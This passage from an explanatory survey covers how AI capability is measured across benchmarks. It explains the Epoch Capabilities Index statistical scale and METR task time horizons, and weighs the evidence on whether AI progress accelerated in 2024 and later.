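| GPT-5.5 | | 60 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 61 | 56 |

A chart that joined versions 3.0 and 4.0 would show the best score falling by 23 points even though no model had become worse. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 also switched order, though the one-point gap in the new version is too small to mean much.

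Adding the drop back to the new scores would not reliably repair the series, because the drop was 21, 23 or 25 points depending on the model. A model with 52 on version 4.0 would get between 73 and 77 on the old scale, so it might have equalled the old record or beaten it by up to four points. The join between 4.0 and 4.1 looks easier because the two models in the table with scores on both versions each lost five points, but both were near the top, and weaker models may have lost a different amount.

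Comparing scores within one version is safer. On version 4.0, the best score rose from 50 in January 2026 to 61 at the end of May. Some of this rise may not be progress, because Artificial Analysis adjusted the Elo scores from one test and replaced the models that graded two of the tests while that version was in use.

Such stretches are short. The company used nine numbered versions between January and November 2026, and by version 5.0 it had added or revised all nine tests since launching version 4.0. Raschka (2026) lists index scores separately for each version in a gallery of language models. He enters "N/A" for a model with no published total on version 5.0, even if it had a score on the previous version.

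## Estimating one capability scale from many benchmarks

Scores from successive versions of an index are hard to join because nobody knows exactly how much harder the new tests are. A statistical capability scale estimates this from the scores. It gives each model one number for its capability and each benchmark one number for its difficulty, so researchers can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

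### Capability minus difficulty

Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score depends on how far its capability is above or below the difficulty of the benchmark:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ the difficulty of benchmark $b$ and $\alpha_b$ its slope. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steeper when a benchmark's questions are more similar in difficulty.

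The table shows the predicted scores on two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 2.

| Capability | Score with a slope of 2 | Score with a slope of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 27% | 44% |
| 2.5 | 73% | 56% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 82% |

On the steep benchmark, going from a capability of 1.5 to 2.5 adds 46 points to the score, but going from 4 to 5 adds less than two. A few mistakes in the answer key would hide a difference that small, so a saturated test is a poor measure of how far a model has moved beyond it. The bottom of the curve has the same problem, since two models can both score about zero on a very hard test even when one is much more capable.

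The equation resembles those of item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Recht and colleagues' skill scale for image classifiers is similar. The main difference from item response theory is that Ho and colleagues use the total score on each benchmark, because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions.

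The S-shape is an assumption. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well.

### Linking old tests to new ones

An invented example shows how the method joins two tests.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | – |
| Q | 88% | 27% |
| R | – | 73% |

Let the old test have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model's capability then equals the log-odds of its score on that test, which puts P at 0 and Q at about 2. Q's 27% on the new test has log-odds of −1. If the new test's slope is also 1, its difficulty is 3, one unit above Q's capability. R's 73% on the new test has log-odds of +1, which puts R at 4. P and R are therefore four units apart, although they have no test in common.

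However, Q's scores alone don't determine the slope of the new test. If the slope were 2, the difficulty would be 2.5 and R would be at 3 instead of 4. The slope can be estimated from another model that took both tests. Suppose S scored 73% on the old test, which puts it at 1. On the new test, S should score 12% if the slope is 1 and 5% if it is 2. A difference of seven percentage points in a weak model's score therefore moves the estimate for R, the strongest model, from 4 to 3, so a reliable link between the tests needs many models that took both.

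Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table. They left out models with three or fewer benchmark results because such models link the benchmarks poorly. A program then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. It estimated 253 numbers, about one for every five scores.

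Because the program minimises squared gaps, a score's influence on a model's estimated capability grows with the square of the curve's steepness at that point, which is

$$\frac{d\,\text{score}}{dC} = \alpha_b \times \text{score} \times (1 - \text{score})$$

With a slope of 2, the steepness is 0.5 at a score of 50% and about 0.039 at 98%, so a score of 98% has less than a hundredth of the weight of a score of 50%. A plain average gives a solved test full weight until somebody removes it, whereas this method automatically reduces the test's influence on the estimates for the strongest models and still uses it to place the weaker ones.

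### Fixing the zero and the unit

The scores do not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the differences between capabilities and difficulties stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. (WinoGrande tests whether a system can work out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to.) Using other benchmarks instead changed the estimates very little.

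The zero on the capability scale is a convention, as it is in degrees Celsius, so it makes no sense to call one model "twice as capable" as another. The gaps between models can still be compared. For example, GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65 (the last two at their high reasoning settings), so o1-mini is slightly more than halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

### From the raw scale to the ECI

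Epoch AI converts the raw capabilities into more convenient numbers. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the ECI gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, which amounts to

$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C_m - C_{\text{Claude 3.5 Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Claude 3.5 Sonnet}}}$$

In Ho and colleagues' fit, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a raw capability of 1.81, so one raw unit would equal about 24 ECI points. GPT-4 would score 125 points, and o1, with a raw capability of 2.28, would score about 141.

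A model's ECI can change even if nobody has retested it, because Epoch AI estimates all the numbers together. If several new models do well on a benchmark, its estimated difficulty may fall, which affects the ECI of every other model tested on it. A change in either reference model's estimated capability can also shift the other models' scores. Suppose new results raised GPT-5's raw capability from 2.65 to 2.75 and Epoch AI kept it at 150 points. Then o1 would fall from 141.2 to 140.0, and GPT-4 would rise from 125.0 to 125.5. Anyone citing an ECI value should therefore say when they looked it up, and should not combine values from different dates in one chart.

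Any count of the benchmarks in the index should also include a date. Epoch AI's *Overview* reported 41 in June 2026, while its *Included benchmarks* listed 59 in September. Epoch AI may have added 18 benchmarks over the summer, or the overview may already have been out of date in June. *Included benchmarks* is the safer source, because Epoch AI generates it from the settings that produce the index.

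Before fitting the statistical model, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that the score expected from random guessing becomes zero. Otherwise, lucky guesses would count as evidence of some ability.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the equation guarantees only that equal steps in capability produce equal changes in log-odds on any given benchmark, and people may not value those changes equally. When Ho and colleagues added older models, they estimated the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 raw units and the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, although many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. They suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump less noticeable, or that the estimates for the oldest models are unreliable because those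 models have so few scores.

### Evidence for a single dimension

A single number can summarise many benchmarks only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The typical correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's account is careless in places. It gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15, and swaps the two category figures in one passage.)

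These correlations are strong, but they partly reflect the age of the models. Newer models have usually had more training and beat older ones at almost everything. Suppose there are four generations of three models each, and every model beats all models from earlier generations on two tests, but within each generation the two tests rank the models in opposite orders. The rank correlation across all 12 models is still 0.89. Someone who relied on that figure and used one test to choose among the newest three models would pick the one that ranks last on the other test.

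Epoch AI warns about this effect. The models with a METR time horizon range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), so their scores will correlate with almost anything that improved over those years. The Fiction.liveBench results cover only models released since December 2024, so general progress over time inflates their correlations with other benchmarks less. The ECI has a median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, but that is weak evidence because those benchmarks are part of the index.

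A stricter check is whether a single capability estimate for each model predicts its scores on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues report $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the benchmark's average score. $R^2$ averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Across all the scores, the typical error was about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 2023 model from a 2025 model, but often not to distinguish two leading models.

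Some of the prediction errors differ by developer. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models generally did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

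In 2025, Greg Burnham looked for such patterns in essentially the same data using principal component analysis, which finds the dimensions along which scores vary most. According to Ho and colleagues, two components explained most of the variation, and one was roughly the general capability that their own method measures. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", because models that score high on it are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics, like many Claude models. Two models with the same ECI can therefore have quite different strengths, and a year of progress mainly in coding could raise ECI as much as a year of progress mainly in vision.

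### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations for the correlations. Models may have a common underlying ability, like IQ in humans, that helps with every kind of task. Alternatively, AI companies may work on every domain separately, for example by buying training data for each, and release a model only when it has improved at most of them, which would make scores rise together.

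Some results suggest that a common ability underlies performance on different tasks. Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on. On MirrorCode, in which a model writes a large program from scratch, models do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Developers' work on one domain at a time does not easily explain either result. But puzzles and programming tasks are well defined and have answers that are easy to check, so the results are weaker evidence about work that is harder to judge.

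If a common ability explains the correlations between benchmark scores, a rise in the ECI is some evidence of improvement at tasks that no benchmark covers. If companies instead improve each domain separately, a higher ECI may not be evidence of improvement in domains they have neglected, and the correlations could weaken once companies specialise.

### How the choice of tests shapes the scale

The set of benchmarks defines what "general" capability means. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning and was far from covering all economically useful work. The current list still has a lot of mathematics. Six of the 13 benchmarks that Epoch AI runs itself are mathematics tests, although two of these are old versions of FrontierMath.

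Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by dropping some at random and repeating the fit 100 times. The estimated pace of progress stayed about the same on average, which suggests that no single benchmark has much influence on it. But every random selection came from the same pool. If that pool contains no tests of repairing machines, dropping a tenth of it cannot show how well models repair machines.

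The way questions are grouped into benchmarks also affects the estimate. Suppose one benchmark alone would place a model at 2, another would place it at 3, and both have equal influence. The combined estimate would be about 2.5. Splitting the second benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would raise the estimate to about 2.67, even though no model had answered a new question. Ho and colleagues point out this weakness and suggest using results for individual questions where they are available.

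The ECI includes several families of related tests, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and CL-bench and CL-bench Life. Newer versions usually contain new and harder tasks, so counting them separately is reasonable. But it also means that a kind of work gains influence on the index whenever somebody publishes another test of it.

Very hard new benchmarks cause a different problem, because their estimated difficulty depends heavily on the slope and on a few answers. If the best model scores 1% on a test with a slope of 2, the test's difficulty is 2.3 units above that model's capability. A score of 2% would put it 1.9 units above, and a score of 1% with a slope of 1 would put it 4.6 units above. A wrong guess about the slope can move the estimate by more than twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and one lucky answer on a test of 100 questions can move it by about a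 third of that distance. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. The estimates should improve once several models reach the steep part of the curve, but earlier values will then shift.

Specialised models can get a low ECI even if they are excellent in their own field. Epoch AI accepts this because the index is meant to measure breadth. The ECI would therefore largely miss a breakthrough by a system that does only one thing. Epoch AI also publishes separate scales for software engineering and mathematics.

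Developers may also tune their models for well-known benchmarks. To check for signs of this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which at least one major developer had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a ninth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The difference was not statistically significant, but with nine benchmarks in one group and ten in the other, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Publishing a score is also weak evidence that a developer tuned its model for that benchmark.

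### Easy questions and hard questions

Ho and colleagues' equation implies that a rise in capability changes a model's performance on easy and hard tasks in a predictable way. But models might gain more on hard tasks than the equation predicts from their results on easy ones, and a single capability score would then not capture all of the improvement.

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CurveShift* using METR's tasks, which they grouped by how long skilled humans take to complete them. They compared models from before September 2024 with later ones, choosing that date because OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, that month. They also calculated the results to expect if a single ability had risen while the difficulty of each task stayed the same. The figures are the yearly rise in the success rate, in percentage points.

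| Human working time | Before September 2024 | After | After, predicted from one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | About 0 | 2 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

The fastest gains moved from short tasks to longer ones, and a single rising ability predicts most of this shift without any change in the nature of progress. Models had little room left to improve on the shortest tasks, while longer tasks had reached the part of the curve where success rises fastest with ability. The predicted rise is 8 points too low for the longest tasks, a gap that Meng and colleagues investigate further, and 14 points too high for tasks of 1 to 4 minutes.

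METR's data cannot show whether the extra gain on the longest tasks comes from the models, because newer models usually run with newer agent software. Meng and colleagues therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, in which 66 models attempted problems from programming contests without such software. The contests had labelled each problem easy, medium or hard. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems only, then checked its results on the 350 hard ones.

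Models released after September 2024 did better on the hard problems than their ability predicted, by about 0.40 in log-odds, which is enough to raise the success rate from 18% to 25%. The 95% interval is 0.16 to 0.67 if the uncertainty comes only from the choice of problems. When Meng and colleagues treated each developer's models as one group, the interval included zero. Without OpenAI's models, the effect falls to about a third of its size. The researchers assumed that the hard problems separate strong models from weak ones as sharply as the other problems do. Their best estimate is that the hard problems separate them less sharply, which would give an effect of about 0.74.

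*CurveShift* suggests that a single number captures most of the change but can understate recent progress on hard problems, though it covers only one kind of programming and does not test the ECI itself. The ECI uses only a benchmark's total score, so it could not detect such a pattern within a benchmark.

### A general factor and six particular ones

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, examined the one-number assumption across different kinds of questions. They used over 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran six benchmarks on openly available models. They compared six statistical structures and preferred one that combines a general ability $g$ with a separate ability $f_k$ for each benchmark:

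$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(a_0\,g + a_k f_k - d)$$

Here $d$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_0$ and $a_k$ measure how strongly the question depends on each ability. Setting $a_k$ to zero gives the one-number version.

Hardy and colleagues compared the structures by measuring how well each one distinguished right answers from wrong ones in data not used to fit it. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1. The structure with one general ability scored 0.90, and adding the benchmark-specific abilities raised this to 0.95. A structure with six unrelated abilities also scored 0.95, but it could not account for the links between benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the general ability is real and stable, but that describing models by it alone is untenable.

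The general factor rose reliably with model size. This favours a common cause over separate work on each domain, since making a model larger does not target any particular benchmark. Other changes had uneven effects across skills. Models with a chat template, a sign that developers had trained them to follow instructions, were much stronger on the factor specific to following instructions, but slightly weaker on the general factor and clearly weaker on the one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Averaging the six scores could therefore make better instruction-following look like general progress.

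Ranking the models by the general factor instead of their leaderboard score gave a fairly similar overall order, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there. The leaderboard has thousands of similar models, many of them variants of a few base models, so the top ranks probably changed more than they would among the few hundred models in the ECI.

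### The order and the distances

Two methods can rank models in almost the same order and still disagree about how much better one model is than another. Measuring the pace of progress requires knowing the size of these differences. Zhu (2026) ran into this problem in *The Price of Intelligence* when estimating how fast the price of a given level of AI capability had fallen.

Zhu built another capability scale from 4,605 scores of 782 models, and its ranking has a correlation of 0.93 with that of the ECI. The method differs from Ho and colleagues' in two ways. It estimates ten benchmarks, called anchors, separately and then uses them to link older and newer tests. It also fits the log-odds of the scores instead of the scores themselves:

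$$\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b) + \text{error}$$

Because the typical error is assumed to be the same at every score, a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to 67%. Tests near saturation therefore influence the estimates much more than in Ho and colleagues' fit, and a few leaked or faulty questions can distort the estimates more.

Zhu then checked whether the anchors worked the same way for models from different years, after allowing for the models' general capability. Six of the nine anchors that could be checked did not, which could be a sign of contamination but could also have other causes. Leaving out those six hardly changed the order of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it reduced the estimated annual fall in the price of a given capability from 59% to 32%. Zhu's main method, which allows for uncertainty in the capability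 estimates, gave a smaller change, from 40% to 29%, and the interval for that change included zero.

The measured pace of progress was less sensitive to the choice of anchors. The average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations between January 2025 and July 2026 with all ten anchors, and by 1.55 without the six. Removing the six mainly changed the estimated relation between price and capability, which depends on how the models are spread out along the scale. A claim about the overall rise may therefore still hold after a change of anchors, even when a claim about the distance between particular models does not.

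Capability estimates are less certain for older and weaker models because they have fewer scores. In Zhu's data, the typical standard error was 0.187 for the least capable fifth of models and 0.084 for the most capable fifth. The start of a long trend is therefore less certain than its end. Developers also supplied 40% of the scores on the anchors, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks, so the link between old and new tests depends heavily on results that developers reported for their own models.

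The scale also describes some skills much better than others. Zhu estimated models' abilities separately from each of five benchmarks with results for individual questions, then compared these estimates with general capability. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10, so a model's general capability barely predicted how well it solved them.

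## What the data say about the pace of progress

Researchers have measured the pace of recent AI progress by how quickly models saturate new benchmarks, how many points a year they gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and how fast the length of tasks they can complete grows. All three measures indicate fast progress. The ECI and the task lengths also suggest that the pace roughly doubled in 2024, but the same measurement flaw could have produced both results.

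### How long benchmarks last

GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, appeared in late 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts scored 65% and the best model 39% at launch, and that leading models passed the experts within about a year. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose even faster, by 57 points in eight months.

ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from 2025, remained difficult for AI systems for longer. People succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, while the leading systems started below 5% and were still far behind people at the end of the year. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra has since done much better on these puzzles, even without writing out its reasoning. It is hard to say whether ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, is still a useful benchmark, because GPT-6 Astra comes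 close to a perfect score only with software that uses OpenAI's own features.

A benchmark's lifetime also depends on its design. The table applies Ho and colleagues' equation to a hypothetical benchmark and assumes the best model gains 0.689 capability units a year. A higher slope means the questions are closer in difficulty.

| Best score at publication | Slope | Time until the best score reaches 90% |
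|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 19 months |
| 40% | 4 | 11 months |
| 10% | 6 | 13 months |

The pace of progress is the same in every row. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) finds that, in the ECI's data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. That change alone would shorten their lifetimes by a third. Short lifetimes are therefore good evidence that models are improving, but poor evidence that progress is speeding up.

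### Points per year on the ECI

A capability scale should avoid this problem, because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope along with the models' capabilities. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had gained 0.55 raw units a year since 2023, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When they fitted a line with one bend to show a change of pace, the bend fell in April 2024. Their results are as follows, converted at about 24 ECI points to a raw unit.

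| Period | Raw units per year | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 0.352 | 8.4 |
| After April 2024 | 0.689 | 16.4 |
| Whole period, as a straight line | 0.55 | 13.1 |

The data end in late 2025. Epoch AI warns that the absolute slopes mean nothing by themselves, and that only a change in slope shows that progress has sped up or slowed down.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the gain came from better algorithms. They assume that

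$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $C$ is capability, $F$ the computing power used in training, $k$ the return on extra computing power and $b$ the quality of the algorithms. Among leading models, $b$ rose by about 0.3 units a year. Better algorithms alone would thus have produced a little over half of the overall gain, and the computing power needed for a given capability would have fallen about sixfold a year. But they estimated $k$ from only three families of Llama models, and depending on the family and the method, the fall could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold.

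### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon measures progress in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, professionals attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Each model then gets six runs at each task, and METR fits a curve to its results:

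$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ the human working time, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers estimated for each model. The 50% horizon is the length at which $p$ is one half, which gives $t_{50} = 2^{a/b}$. For an 80% chance of success, the horizon is

$$t_{80} = t_{50} \times 2^{-1.39/b}$$

so the two are further apart when $b$ is small and success falls off slowly as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* copied these values, with 95% intervals, from METR's data file in October 2026.

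| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 1.4. The choice of success rate therefore greatly affects comparisons between two models, although METR finds very similar long-run trends at both rates.

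GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

The time in which the 50% horizon doubles has become shorter.

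| Estimate | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| From 2024, original tasks | 8 times | 4 months |
| Recent models, Time Horizon 1.1 | About 10 times | 3.6 months |

The first two figures come from METR's original study, which presented the change in 2024 only as a possibility. The last comes from *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a commentary on the larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026.

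On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Newsroom America says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

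### Limits of the task suite

By May 2026, the best models were too capable for the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks to measure well, and METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon already ran from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, a range of 3.5 doublings, or 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

Because the best models now fail few tasks, small decisions in the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. At the same doubling time, a 20% reduction equals a little over a month of progress.

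The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis to account for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts, and tasks whose times METR had to estimate. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

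An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number cancels out when two horizons are compared, but an error that grows with the length of the task doesn't. If METR's testers on the longest tasks worked twice as fast as those on the short ones, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true trend would include one more doubling than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

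### Equal multiples, unequal steps

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line in the equation with a flexible curve $f$, shared by all the systems:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,f(\log_2 t)$$

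The curve relating task length to difficulty for models is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for models than a 2-minute one. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

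Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve on task families they had left out of the fit. It predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures, mostly because it did better for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 period. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on its tasks, even where the minutes on its axis are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, which does not depend on their choice of curve.

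However, their result calls for caution about longer tasks. The tasks they analysed take people up to about 30 hours. If the curve flattens again beyond that, the horizon will rise sharply after a modest gain in ability, and if it steepens, the horizon would seem to stall.

### Straight lines and exponentials

The ECI has risen roughly in a straight line since 2024, and the time horizon has grown exponentially. Both can describe the same progress. Ho and colleagues compared capability with the time horizons of the models that had both, and found that

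$$\text{horizon in minutes} = \exp(3.69\,C - 4.58)$$

The formula explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon ($R^2$ = 0.85). The table gives the formula's results for GPT-4, GPT-5 and an imaginary model halfway between them.

| Model | Raw capability | ECI | Horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 125 | 3.8 minutes |
| Halfway | 2.125 | 137.5 | 26 minutes |
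| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 3 hours |

The first 12.5-point increase in ECI adds about 22 minutes to the time horizon, and the next 12.5 points add about 155. Progress therefore appears to accelerate strongly when measured in minutes but not when measured in ECI points. A gradual acceleration may come entirely from the choice of unit.

Neither unit is obviously right. Lewis points out that, measured in minutes, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293) to Opus 4.6 (719) is bigger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which sounds absurd as a statement about capability. He suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A person may need seconds for a multiplication and weeks to learn enough to answer a doctoral exam question, but few would say that someone who can do both is thousands of times more capable than someone who can only multiply. On this view,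 exponential growth in time horizons corresponds to steady growth in ability.

Employers pay for labour by the hour, so minutes may be the better unit for estimating economic value. The ECI's equal steps follow from the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues assumed. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones instead, along with data on use and economic effects, which arrive later but are easier to interpret.

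### A sharp break

A sudden change of pace is harder to explain away. If $h = g(C)$ is any smooth rising conversion from capability to another scale, the speed on the new scale is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = g'(C)\,\frac{dC}{dt}$$

$C$ has the same value just before and just after the break, so $g'(C)$ does too. Dividing one slope by the other therefore cancels $g'(C)$, and the ratio of the slopes is the same on every such scale.

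If the best model at the time of the April 2024 break had a raw capability of 1.7, the formula gives a horizon of 5.4 minutes.

| | Before the break | After the break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in raw units per year | 0.352 | 0.689 | 1.96 |
| Speed at the break, in minutes per year | 7.1 | 13.8 | 1.96 |
| Gain over a whole year, in minutes | 4 | 64 | 16 |

The conversion preserves the ratio of slopes at the break but not the comparison of whole years. Claims about acceleration should therefore be based on slopes close to the break, although few models are available there to estimate them from.

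### How strong is the evidence for 2024?

Ho and colleagues had decided to count a change as an acceleration if the later slope was at least twice the earlier one. They report a ratio of 1.95, just below that threshold. With sparser data going back to 2019, they found a ratio of about 1.7 in mid-2024. The threshold of 2 is only a convention, and 1.95 is practically the same as 2.05, so the near miss is weak evidence against an acceleration.

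False alarms are a bigger problem. When Ho and colleagues ran their test on simulated data in which progress was perfectly steady, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on how noisy the data were and how long a period they covered. Even if the test always detected a real doubling of the pace, someone who initially gave a doubling a 50% chance could raise that estimate to only 72% after the test reported an acceleration.

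Even this may be too generous, because the simulated scores came from the same equation that Ho and colleagues then fitted to them. The 38% therefore leaves out any errors that arise because real benchmarks do not follow the equation. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

METR's data seem to provide independent support. The doubling time fell from seven months to four at about the same date, a speed-up of 1.75 times. Lewis argues that a change in the tests could explain both results.

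The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are very short software actions, and most of the others are longer jobs from another collection. A long job may need ten short steps in a row. If a model's success on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success on the whole job rises from 35% to 60%. So the same improvement has much more effect on the longer tasks, which models reached around 2024. An odd result from Lewis fits this explanation. When he changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every short task it had failed, its horizon fell by about 25%, because the fitted curve became steeper.

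In the ECI's case, many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mainly in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived the same year and are especially good at such tests. If the mix of tests shifted towards these models' strengths, their capability would seem to rise faster than it did across all kinds of work. The rule about sharp breaks can't exclude this possibility, because it applies only when measured ability varies smoothly with true ability, and a change of tests can alter that relationship abruptly just when the pace seems to change.

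The argument is stronger for METR than for the ECI because METR fits one slope per model to short and long tasks together. Ho and colleagues' equation gives each benchmark its own slope, which should absorb simple differences of this kind. Lewis calls the evidence for his explanation of the ECI far from conclusive. One result that supports his explanation is that Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a single benchmark whose scores don't depend on a changing mix of tests. However, Epoch AI did find acceleration on a group of mathematics benchmarks.

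Progress after April 2024 was very probably fast, and probably faster than before, but it is much less certain that its speed doubled. The best check would be running models from 2023 to 2025 on one fixed set of tasks that covers the whole range of difficulty, with similar slopes throughout.

### A further speed-up at Anthropic

A newer claim of acceleration is based on data that outsiders cannot examine. METR worked inside the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. More broadly, METR estimates that the pace has about doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in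 its own research, but calls that figure very uncertain.

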